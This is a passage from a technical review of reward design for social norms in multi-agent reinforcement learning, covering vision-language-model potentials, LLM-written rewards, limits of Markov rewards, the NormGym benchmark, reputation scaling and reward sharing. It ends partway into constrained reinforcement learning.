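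Many of the errors were systematic. In the table-top tasks, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Some comparisons are also ambiguous. For example, if a robot has moved a drawer closer to its goal but lost its grip on the handle, whether its situation has improved depends on how much the grip matters.

VLM-PBRS relies on policy invariance to tolerate such errors. To test this, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave a controlled share of wrong answers on the door task, and ran each setting 20 times. When fewer than half the answers were correct, they tended to hold the robot back at first. But even when every answer was wrong, the robot eventually learned the task and outperformed robots trained without shaping.

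This result supports the guarantee, but it makes the gains harder to attribute to the model's knowledge. If completely wrong answers can help, other features of the potential might help too. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the potential may make exploration more efficient in general. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a constant potential of 0.45 subtracts 0.0045 from the robot's reward at each step, which may make familiar actions look slightly worse than untried ones. The settings also differed, since the shaped robots learned from their latest 200,000 steps while the unshaped ones kept up to a million. The small gains on the door and drawer tasks, where the model did no better than guessing, are therefore weak evidence that it understood those tasks.

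### Judging which robot contributed more

The arm in those experiments worked alone. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to address a problem that arises only in teams, which is working out which agent earned a shared reward. At each decision, a model receives the camera views of two robots and a prompt to act as a referee. It picks the robot that is contributing more to the team, or calls a tie. The program asks about each pair in both orders to reduce the model's bias towards the first or second position.

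It then fits scores to the answers with the same formula as VLM-PBRS and scales them so that the robots' potentials add up to 1. With two robots, each robot's potential is the share of comparisons it wins. If one robot goes from a tie to winning both comparisons, its potential rises from 0.5 to 1 and, with γ = 0.99, it receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.49. The other robot's potential drops from 0.5 to 0, so it receives −0.5.

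In the three test tasks, two robots face the doorway problem, three herd sheep into another room, and four collect balls. The team earns 1 for finishing and loses 1 for a collision or for running out of time. Robots may also run out of battery and leave for a while.

The table gives the success rate after training for different weights on the potential. A weight of 0 is MAPPO without shaping.

| Weight ρ | Doorway | Herding sheep | Collecting balls |
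|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 52% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 66% | 47% |
| 1 | 52% | 68% | 46% |
| 5 | 40% | 51% | 39% |

The potential clearly helped, and its weight mattered little between 0.1 and 1. Results differed outside that range, which shows, as with V-GEPF, that training had not reached the best policies, since those do not depend on the weight. Asking the model to score each robot directly, instead of comparing robots, made learning less stable and lowered success overall.

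Wang and colleagues also tested V-GEPF on these tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the larger model. V-GEPF was competitive with the other existing methods, but its success rate was below 50% on all three tasks and always lower than that of their own method. They suggest that choosing a new sentence from training records works poorly when feedback arrives late. This is a useful test of V-GEPF outside football, although the researchers were comparing it with a method they had developed.

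The referee's answers were often wrong. Wang and colleagues checked them against a detailed formula for each robot's progress. Across the three tasks, GPT-5.1 was correct 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%, while three smaller models ranged from 43% to 52%. Random guessing would be correct about a third of the time, because there are three possible answers, including a tie. Most errors occurred when both robots faced a wall and their cameras showed nothing useful. More accurate referees produced better teams in these experiments, and stronger models have appeared since.

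Repeating the question also helped, especially with weaker models. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the error. But repetition averages out only random mistakes, not bias, so the estimates approach the scores implied by the model's typical answers, which may be wrong.

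Such a bias could matter when two robots meet at a doorway and one waits so that the other can pass. A referee that looks for visible progress may credit only the robot that moves, so the waiting robot would lose potential for doing what the team needs. The loss cancels over the episode, but early in training it could discourage robots from yielding. The problem would not show up in the accuracy figures, because the formula used to check the answers also measures progress.

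The robots learned to get through the doorway in simulation. Wang and colleagues also scanned a real room, trained two robots in a virtual copy of it, and ran 25 trials in the room itself. In 16 of them, both robots got through within two minutes without a collision. The trials show that the trained policy works outside the simulator, but because they had no comparison group, they don't show how much the potential contributed. The team loses its reward if the robots collide, so taking turns requires competence and coordination but doesn't require either robot to sacrifice reward for the other.

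*MARS-RA* also repeats Harutyunyan and colleagues' claim that a dynamic potential can safely express any reward. Behboudian and colleagues refuted this claim in 2020, but *MARS-RA*'s method does not depend on it, because its potential scores the robots' current situation rather than reproducing a chosen reward.

### Scores from language models

Some researchers have a language model score a written description of the state instead of a picture. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model divides a task into subgoals, such as picking up a key and then unlocking a door. It also gives each state a number from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g, and a multiple of this number is the potential. The shaping reward is

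F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

The paper argues that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged however wrong the scores are. That is true while the subgoal stays the same, but the shaping rewards no longer cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent picks up the key, which raises the score for that subgoal from 0 to 1 and earns the agent 0.9. The next subgoal, unlocking the door, has a score of 0, so the next step deducts 0 instead of 1. The agent keeps the 0.9 as a bonus for completing the first subgoal.

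A needless subgoal can then change the best policy. If reaching the final goal earns a reward of 1, a one-step detour reduces that reward's discounted value by only a tenth, much less than the bonus. This is a realistic concern because the model's plans for 20 small tasks contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the reference plans. Using the new subgoal's score for the arrival term, γΦ(s′, g′), would restore the cancellation.

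The paper's numerical check could not reveal the problem, because its three-state example has no change of subgoal. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials tested, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the base reward. A small training experiment did not test the shaping either, because scoring every step would have taken weeks on the researchers' computers. Over three short runs each, agents with plans but no shaping succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO agents. The plans could not help, because their wording never matched the phrases the program used to detect a completed subgoal.

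In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that existing models can recognise progress. They tested seven language and vision-language models, without further training, on household tasks and simulated science experiments. Given two partly completed attempts at the same task, the models identified the one that was further along 92.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate at placing an attempt on a list of milestones, choosing the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing.

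These judgements concern what an agent has already achieved, whereas the ideal potential, V*, measures the return it can still obtain. A robot that has collected three of four items and then locked itself in a cupboard has made a lot of progress but can expect little further return. The judgements also concern a single agent's task, so the study did not test whether a model that recognises progress well can also recognise that one robot has cut in front of another.

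Zhao and colleagues then used the milestones as potentials to train language agents. In every configuration they tested, these agents succeeded more often than agents trained only on the final outcome. However, their method deliberately gives up the exact cancellation by using γ in the shaping formula but discounting the resulting rewards by a smaller factor, γρ, where ρ here is a setting between 0 and 1. If γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an agent that reaches a potential of 0.5 on its next step and stays there keeps a tenth of that potential, 0.05, for the first step, 0.045 for the second, and so on. The agent therefore earns more for making progress early and keeping it, and the usual guarantee no longer applies.

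## Why is common sense hard to state as a reward when agents interact?

A reward function must give a number to every situation, but the sensible number often depends on things the situation doesn't show, such as what happened earlier, what other people expect or which customs hold locally. Language models can write a reward function if somebody describes the norm in words, but they are much less reliable at working out a local norm from how others behave.

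### What the right number depends on

Traffic rules have exceptions. A car should stay out of the oncoming lane, but most people would expect a driver to cross into it to pass a parked van, and to wait behind the van if a cyclist is coming the other way. A designer can write any one of these exceptions into a reward, but ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways, and the designer has to decide what is sensible in each before training starts.

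The aim can also change during a match. Ma and colleagues point out that a football team without a clear lead often attacks, while a team that is far ahead concentrates on keeping its formation and the ball. A designer could express this with a potential that depends on the score. Their own method, V-GEPF, uses the same sentence throughout a match, so the instruction to the team doesn't change with the score.

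Some norms depend on what others expect. Suppose a driver with priority at a junction stops to wave another car through. The other driver expected to wait and hesitates, so the first driver gives up, and both set off at once. Stopping would have been considerate if the other driver had expected it. The positions and speeds of the two cars are the same in both cases, so a reward computed from them is the same too. A designer can use visible clues, such as a flash of the headlights, but drivers may read the same flash as "go ahead" or as "watch out".

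A convention is right only if others share it. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and collide, each losing 5 points of reward, unless both keep right or both keep left. If 20% of the other robots keep right, a newcomer loses 4 points on average by keeping right and 1 by keeping left. A designer who wants the newcomer to keep right would have to add a bonus of more than 3 points for doing so, and the newcomer would then collide in four meetings out of five. The same bonus would do no harm in a building where everybody keeps right.

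Other duties fall on a group. When a football team attacks, one of its two central defenders, A and B, should stay back, and it doesn't matter which. If the designer rewards each defender for staying back, both stay, and if the designer rewards each for going forward, both go. No pair of individual scores can rank both good arrangements above both bad ones. The team's total when only A stays plus its total when only B stays always equals its total when both stay plus its total when both go, because each sum counts every individual score once. The designer therefore has to score the pair together, for instance with 1 if exactly one defender stays back. But if both go forward, that score doesn't show which of them should have stayed.

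Norms also differ between places. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home worker who has to learn the unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is acceptable to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. A designer could add the location to the state and give each place its own reward, but would need to know the customs of every place in advance.

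Ma and colleagues list changing goals as one of three reasons why learned policies depart from common sense. Another is that common sense is tacit, so people acquire it through long experience and can't easily turn it into a formula. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single four-legged robot. A language model writes a reward for trotting forward, but the robot may earn a high return by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. Anyone watching would see that this is not a trot. The method therefore uses a second model to analyse videos of the trained robot and suggest corrections to the reward. Across seven tasks, human judges preferred the resulting behaviour to that of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest gain. Judging whether a football team is well spread out is probably similar, but with eleven players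 to watch instead of one robot.

The remaining reason is that the simulator is imperfect, and the football teams may have exploited its loopholes. For example, if a simulator leaves out injuries, reckless tackles have no downside, and agents may learn to make them.

### A rule that no reward can express

Even a designer who knows exactly what is acceptable may be unable to write it as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Nearly all the rewards discussed so far are of this kind. Suppose a designer divides an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses this division if every acceptable policy has the highest possible return from the start and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues proved that for some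 environments and divisions, no Markov reward expresses the division.

Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A similar rule for doorways is small enough to check by hand. A robot passes through two doorways on every trip, and people don't mind which side it keeps to as long as it uses the same side at both. The robot returns to the middle of the corridor between doorways, so the state records only which doorway comes next. Let a and b be the rewards for going left and right at the first doorway, and let c and d be the discounted rewards for going left and right at the second.

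| Side at each doorway | Acceptable? | Return | Return if going left earns 1 (no discount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a + c | 2 |
| Right, right | Yes | b + d | 0 |
| Left, right | No | a + d | 1 |
| Right, left | No | b + c | 1 |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The designer therefore can't choose numbers that make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. This is the same arithmetic as for the two defenders, with two moments in place of two players.

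The designer can still get acceptable behaviour by rewarding one side, as in the last column, so that the robot always keeps left. But under that reward, a robot that always keeps right scores lower than one that weaves from side to side, although people find only the first acceptable. This matters if the robot has to keep to whichever side the people around it use. People seem to judge behaviour as a whole. Abel and colleagues cite evidence that when people reward a learning agent by hand, their rewards depend on its entire policy and not only on the current state.

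*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express when the discount can vary from step to step. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a condition about time, which says that an earlier step may reduce how strongly one future is preferred to another, by the discount factor, but may not reverse the preference. The doorway rule violates this condition because the robot should go the same way at the second doorway as it did at the first, so its first choice reverses which second choice is better. Abel and Ho (2026) restate the result for cognitive scientists in *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

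### When memory repairs it

The designer can also solve this doorway problem by adding a memory like the one that recorded which robot arrived first. If m records the side the robot takes at the first doorway, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the second doorway when the robot's side matches m. Of the four policies, only the two acceptable ones then earn this reward.

Many everyday norms need this kind of repair. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two examples. An agent should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, and it should serve food only if its hands have been washed and have touched nothing dirty since. In each case, the agent needs to remember only one yes-or-no fact. The paper's algorithms let an agent learn what to remember, so a designer doesn't have to specify it.

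The memory needed to track a norm stays manageable as long as the norm sorts all possible histories into a limited number of types. *Reward Machines* states that, given a finite set of regular expressions, or patterns of events, an automaton can produce the reward if the past affects it only through which patterns the history matches. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses models to build such automata from plain-language descriptions.

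Storing the whole history would cover any norm about the past, but it is rarely practical. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives a bound on the number of histories, which reaches about 10²³ after 20 steps with 10 states and 4 actions. The paper studies how to combine the wishes of several parties who discount the future at different rates. This also requires memory, but the paper shows that one extra number per party is enough.

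Even with memory, a reward can't distinguish between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They have the same return, even if only one of them would have been polite in that state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats such policies as equally good because they lead to the same outcomes. That is reasonable for a fixed environment, but a designer who expects the robot to move to another building might disagree.

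Limits on averages are a more practical problem. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible with no more than one near miss per day on average. Plan A makes 10 deliveries per day with one near miss, and plan B makes 14 with two, so only A is allowed. Now suppose the robot stays parked on half of all days. A then averages 5 deliveries and half a near miss per day, while B averages 7 deliveries and one near miss. Both are within the limit, so B is better. No reward can produce this reversal, because if A has a higher expected return than B, it still does after both are averaged with the same parked days, even if the reward depends on the robot's full history.

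Norms that no reward can express are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any reward, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the designer must know the environment completely.

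That knowledge matters when a norm has to apply in more than one environment. The team proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward suits them all. The environments in the theorem have the same states and actions and differ only in what the actions lead to. A designer may therefore need a different reward for each environment, even when the norm is the same.

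### Can language models write the reward instead?

*The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that hand-written rewards for groups of agents are becoming obsolete. In its example, an engineer spends weeks tuning the reward for a team of furniture-assembling robots, and the robots maximise it by picking up and dropping the same screw. The paper proposes that people describe what they want in words and let a language model write the reward, watch the results and revise the reward. It argues that an instruction to minimise collisions while maximising throughput applies equally to 2 robots or 20, in a warehouse or a hospital, and that people who can't read code can check the instruction.

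Su and colleagues' main evidence is Eureka, a method in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. But Su and colleagues acknowledge that few direct demonstrations involve several agents. They propose five experiments to test their claims, including one with up to 50 agents, but report no results from them. They also acknowledge that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping.

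The hospital example has the same problem. A collision with a patient is worse than one with a shelf, but the instruction doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable to avoid either. The language model has to set a number when it writes the code, so the code now contains the judgement that the designer avoided, and the people who approved the instruction may never see it. The code is also still a reward function, so if it depends only on the current step, it can't express the doorway rule, however well the model interprets it.

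*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026) studied how such rewards affect training in 13 single-agent tasks, nine in grid worlds and four with simulated robots. In most conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards and the researchers trained ten agents with PPO. In the version with revisions, the model could rewrite the reward up to three times after short trial runs. Each time, it received the results and automatic warnings, such as a warning that the agent was earning a high reward but rarely succeeding. The table gives success rates for six of the tasks.

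| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | With revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Navigate four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
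| Reach a target with a robot arm | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

The model's rewards helped a lot in tasks where the agent had to complete several steps in order, but they hurt performance in the lava and four-room tasks. One common fault was giving a small reward for every step of a certain kind. In the key-and-door task, one function gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles, much like the bicycle in 1998, and succeeded about 5% of the time. The reward functions also contained errors about how the software worked, such as the wrong number for an action.

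The model could write very different rewards from the same description. When the researchers trained agents on five of its key-and-door reward functions, with five random seeds each, they attributed about 96% of the variation in success to differences between the functions. A designer who asks for only one reward function therefore risks getting a poor one.

Better models and fuller instructions removed much of this trouble. The researchers gave three models a complete description of the software and a list of common mistakes, and none of the resulting functions misused the software. Claude Opus 5's first reward functions led to success rates of 91.1% in the key-and-door task and 84.2% in the corridor task, and its revised ones led to 99.9% in both. Revising no longer gave a statistically clear benefit for any of the three models, partly because the first attempts were already good.

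This supports Su and colleagues on tasks where success is easy to define, but the revisions depended on a program that could count successes. In two running tasks that had no such count, the program recorded a success rate of zero, warned of reward hacking in every round, and led the model to remove useful parts of its reward. Common sense has no ready-made count of successes either. A designer can count collisions, but judging whether a team shared the work considerately requires the common sense that the reward was supposed to capture.

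Neither work tests a norm between agents. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing how an agent does its task as well as whether it finishes. Its agents choose a sequence of subtasks and carry out each one. GPT-4o wrote either an ordinary reward on states and actions or a two-level reward. In the two-level version, the reward for choosing a subtask can depend on the previous subtask, which is the kind of memory the doorway rule requires.

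The instructions specified the order of work and the route. In a rescue task, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next, and avoid hazardous areas while carrying supplies. In a household task, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. In a kitchen task, it had to chop ingredients in a given order. The table shows how many of the trained agents that completed the task followed the required order perfectly.

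| Task | No instruction | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type first | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Household: alternate items | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

An ordinary reward can't express the first two rules, and GPT-4o often invented variables to compensate, such as one for the type of item last delivered. An ordinary reward could express the kitchen rule, but only one of the working candidates did so correctly. It is evidently easier to reason about "chop the onion" than to work out from coordinates what the agent is chopping. Thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and kitchen agents agreed with these scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the two-level agents 4.76 for finishing one type first and the others 2.42. Both groups of agents received similar ratings for avoiding the hazardous areas, where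 the ordinary reward had all the information it needed.

Including the right information in the reward thus made a large difference with the same language model. But Qian and colleagues gave the model the norm in a sentence, and only one agent had to follow it. The study shows that a model can translate a stated rule into a reward, but not whether it can supply a rule that nobody has stated.

### Learning norms that nobody states

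Li and colleagues built NormGym to test this. A newcomer enters a grid world laid out as a café, bank, library or other public place and has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Each scene has six to ten agents, all subject to a hidden norm. If the newcomer breaks the norm, it receives a penalty and a red cross that everyone can see. The other agents follow scripts, and at least one of them breaks the norm during the learning phase so that the newcomer can learn from the violation.

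The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't succeed by recalling familiar manners. Twelve restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave by the left door. Eleven govern how or when an agent acts, for example by allowing it to move only on even-numbered turns, or to sit only after visiting a marked area. Sixteen set the shape of a queue, and eleven govern how agents share a resource, such as an area that only one agent may occupy at a time.

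The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. After each step, it writes down what it thinks the norm is. It then acts on its final belief in new test situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. It passes a test only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Passed, same layout | Passed, new layout | Goals reached, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
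| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, best of four small models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People, best attempt at each norm | 88% | 88% | 100% |

The large models could do the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it knew what the norm was, but it had trouble finding that out. Opus 5 did worst on norms about shared resources, passing 30.3% of the tests, compared with 69.4% for norms about where to go. The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because it covers only 25 of the norms and takes the best of about four attempts at each.

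The models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. For 56 steps of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated beliefs wrongly included a rule that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents broke this nonexistent rule 173 times in those steps without a penalty, but the belief changed only when the model itself was penalised. The set-up may partly explain why correct behaviour taught the models so little, because they kept a permanent record of violations but saw only the last ten steps of everything else. That can't explain why they learned less from other agents' penalties, which stayed in the record.

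Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms, but this helped only a little. On other norms of the same type, the model's pass rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, and the model still made almost no use of what other agents did.

A model that supplies a potential is worse placed than the newcomer because it only observes and scores other agents. It never breaks the norm itself, so it lacks the kind of evidence these models learned most from. Unless someone specifies the local norm, the model is likely to score behaviour by the norms it has already learned. A robot that correctly joins a zigzag queue could then lose potential for standing out of line.

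NormGym doesn't test familiar norms such as queuing and giving way, which models may judge well because people have written a lot about them. Its penalties are also clearer and more immediate than the frowns and sighs in a real care home. Models newer than the three large ones may do better. For now, the gap between 44.0% and 90.7% for the same model is a good reason to write the local norm into the prompt and to check the model's scores against the judgement of people who live with that norm.

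## What can be done when a norm has to change the optimal policy?

If following a norm reduces an agent's reward, a designer has to change what the agent learns to maximise. The designer can penalise breaches of the norm, withhold task rewards from agents that break it, make agents value each other's rewards, limit how often they may break it, or keep them close to recorded human behaviour. Any of these methods can make considerate behaviour optimal, but a mistake in applying one can make the wrong behaviour optimal.

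### Putting the norm in the reward

The most direct change subtracts a penalty from the base reward:

R′ = R − cN,

where N measures how badly a move breaks the norm and c sets the price. In the corridor, a penalty above 1 for brushing past is enough. In a group, following the norm becomes a Nash equilibrium if each agent's expected penalty for breaking it alone exceeds its gain from doing so.

The designer therefore has to detect breaches and set suitable penalties for them. If a sensor registers only half of the robot's breaches, the corridor penalty has to exceed 2. If the robot loses 12 whenever it comes near anyone, and can't collect its reward of 10 without doing so, its best policy is to stay where it is.

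In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived reward terms from a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle whose paths cross. Each player starts with 50 points, can only change speed, and loses points while doing so. The first to cross earns another 50. A collision wipes out both scores and deducts 150 points from the pedestrian and 100 from the vehicle.

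The team identified three features of good coordination from 3,456 games between 96 people. Outcome predictability means the outcome becomes predictable early. Value alignment means the players' priorities complement each other, so one claims the crossing while the other yields. Advantage awareness means the better-placed player, for instance the closer or faster one, tends to go first.

They then trained two agents with PPO against the same pool of fixed opponents. One agent's reward came from its own score, its progress and its predicted collision risk. The other agent's reward also included, at each step,

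0.010 × ΔW/100 − 0.010 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 × |S − 90|/90.

W is the predicted total score of both players, and ΔW is its change since the last step. E is the uncertainty about the outcome, accumulated since the start of the game. S is the sum of two angles calculated from the players' speeds and distances. An angle of 0° means that a player favours only its own progress, and 90° means that it favours only the other's.

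The W term rewards only a fall in collision risk. The predicted scores are 100 and 50 whoever crosses first, and a collision gives −250 in total, so if p is the probability of a collision, W is 150(1 − p) − 250p = 150 − 400p. The term resembles potential-based shaping, but it leaves out the learner's discount factor of 0.99, and the published formula doesn't set W to zero at the end. The other two terms are ordinary penalties that the agent never gets back.

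Yang and colleagues describe the reward as covering all three features, but it has no separate term for advantage awareness. A driver that always speeds up while a timid pedestrian stops could therefore avoid both penalties, even when the pedestrian was better placed to go first. Such a driver is easy to predict, and the two angles can still add up to 90°.

The agent with the norm terms finished training with a predicted collision probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the other agent. Its angles summed to about 90° instead of 75°. But it was rewarded for improving both quantities, and the team had also doubled its separate penalty for collision risk and changed other weights. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the norm terms.

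A tournament among ten policies is more informative because it used the game's actual scores. The agent with the norm terms had the highest joint score and the highest individual score. The agent without them had a fairly good individual score but a notably lower joint score. Since considerate play earned more even individually, the agent without the norm terms had probably not learned to play as well as it could. So some of the improvement came from playing better, which didn't require changing the optimal policy.

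Neither agent played against people. In a separate test with 24 new participants, the team used small networks that imitated a prompted language model. When the prompt described the three features, the joint score was nearly four times the score with a plain prompt and 43% higher than the score of human pairs. This result supports the features but doesn't test the reward terms.

### Making the task reward depend on compliance

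The size of a penalty has to be set relative to the task reward. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) avoids setting it directly by scaling the task reward according to the agent's *reputation* w, a number from 0 to 1. If the task reward r is positive, the agent receives wr. If it is negative, the agent receives (2 − w)r. An agent with a reputation of zero therefore receives nothing when the task reward is positive and twice the task reward when it is negative.

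The method uses two kinds of norms. Written rules cover safety and law, and the program replaces any action that breaks them with the closest permitted one. Norms learned from data cover customs such as how sharply to accelerate, and the agent can break these at a cost to its reputation. After each action, the reputation becomes

min{w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ},

where δ is 1 if the action complied with both kinds of norms and falls towards 0 the further it was from complying. A breach lowers the reputation at once, and recovery is slow at first. The setting α controls how quickly the agent regains its reputation.

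A grid world shows why this speed matters. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, and a learned norm forbids walking on a lawn. The table gives the discounted return of three routes.

| Compliant steps needed to recover | Worst route over the lawn | Milder route over the lawn | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
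| 8 | −7 | 73 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With a four-step recovery, the agent can cross the lawn and restore its reputation just in time to collect the 100. The polite route becomes the best only when recovery takes nine steps. That route always returns 67 because an agent on it never loses reputation, so a designer can slow recovery until the polite route is best.

The method deters breaches of a norm only while the agent still has task reward to lose, so a breach after the last reward carries no penalty. Reputation also recovers slowly, which gives an agent whose reputation is 0 little reason to comply again. With α = 0.1, ten compliant steps raise that reputation to less than 0.02, so further breaches near the end of an episode barely reduce the agent's reward.

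In the main experiment, a simulated car had to cross a busy junction and give way to traffic from the north. Its reward favoured speed. The written rules set a speed limit and the right of way, and the learned norms gave a normal range of speeds.

| Norms used | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | about 150 | Legal, but accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | Accelerated normally, then crossed without stopping |
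| Both, with slow recovery | about 225 | Waited and drove like the reference drivers |
| Reference drivers | 217–225 | |

The car with both kinds of norms needed a 45-step recovery. With faster recoveries, it crossed in about 200 steps. Its final behaviour did not differ significantly from that of the reference drivers (p = 0.42), but those drivers were simulated with the same traffic model that enforced the written rules. The experiment shows that the method can reproduce a chosen driving style, but it does not show whether people would find that style considerate.

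### Making agents value each other's rewards

A designer can also leave the norm unstated and make each agent's reward depend on the other agents' rewards as well. For example, suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues receives the sum of both players' rewards.

| Outcome | Original rewards (A, B) | Sum received by each |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −2 |
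| Only A cooperates | −5, 0 | −5 |
| Only B cooperates | 0, −5 | −5 |
| Both defect | −3, −3 | −6 |

If B cooperates, A now gets −2 for cooperating and −5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets −5 for cooperating and −6 for defecting. Cooperating is better either way, and the same is true for B, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

The players don't have to value each other's rewards as much as their own. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

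Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards).

In the game above, cooperating with a cooperator gives −1, while defecting gives −5(1 − s), so cooperation is better if s is below 0.8. Against a defector, cooperating gives −5s and defecting gives −3, so cooperation is better only if s is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.8, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the players could end up in either. The thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) found that players in its version of the game could keep up to three quarters of their rewards.

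Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, asked the weaker question of how large a fraction of the group's total reward each player must receive, on top of its own reward, to make the best outcome for the group *an* equilibrium. If each of n players can give up c to give b to every other player, the required fraction is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 0.5 for two players but only about 0.03 for eleven, because each act of cooperation helps more people. In their version of the tragedy of the commons, where players overuse a shared resource, no finite fraction is enough.

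Willis and colleagues tested reward sharing on learning agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties, and never regrow once it is bare. Selfish agents stripped the patches. The team then gradually lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept. The group's average total reward was 208 when agents kept 46%, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. At 29%, an agent values its own apple about two and a half times as much as another agent's. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, the threshold was about 25%. One agent there became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and getting all its reward from its share of the other agents' rewards.

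Sharing the whole reward equally is simpler, but an idle agent then receives as much as the others, the same problem as with the foraging robots. In both games, agents that kept the larger threshold share did better than agents with a fully shared reward.

Equal sharing also leaves coordination problems unsolved. At the doorway, the robot that goes first earns 2 and the other earns 1, so after summing, each receives 3 whichever goes first. As Garrido-Merchán points out, independent learners with a common reward can still choose actions from different optimal plans. Summing also makes a split of 10 and 0 equivalent to a split of 5 and 5. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) therefore combines a weighted sum of an agent's own and others' rewards with a preference for fairness.

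People in the environment pose a further problem because they have no reward function that a program can read. If being brushed past gives the pedestrian a reward of −3, a robot that gives the pedestrian's reward a weight above one third will give way, but someone has to specify that −3. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) lets agents that can't observe others' rewards judge another agent's situation as if it were their own. In a test with five agents, two valued apples twice as much as the other three did, and the others couldn't see this. Those two ate about as many apples as everyone else, but the same happened when agents knew the true rewards.

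### Limiting how often agents break the norm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the task reward and the norm separate. Each breach has a cost C, and the agent maximises its expected return subject to

expected total cost ≤ d,

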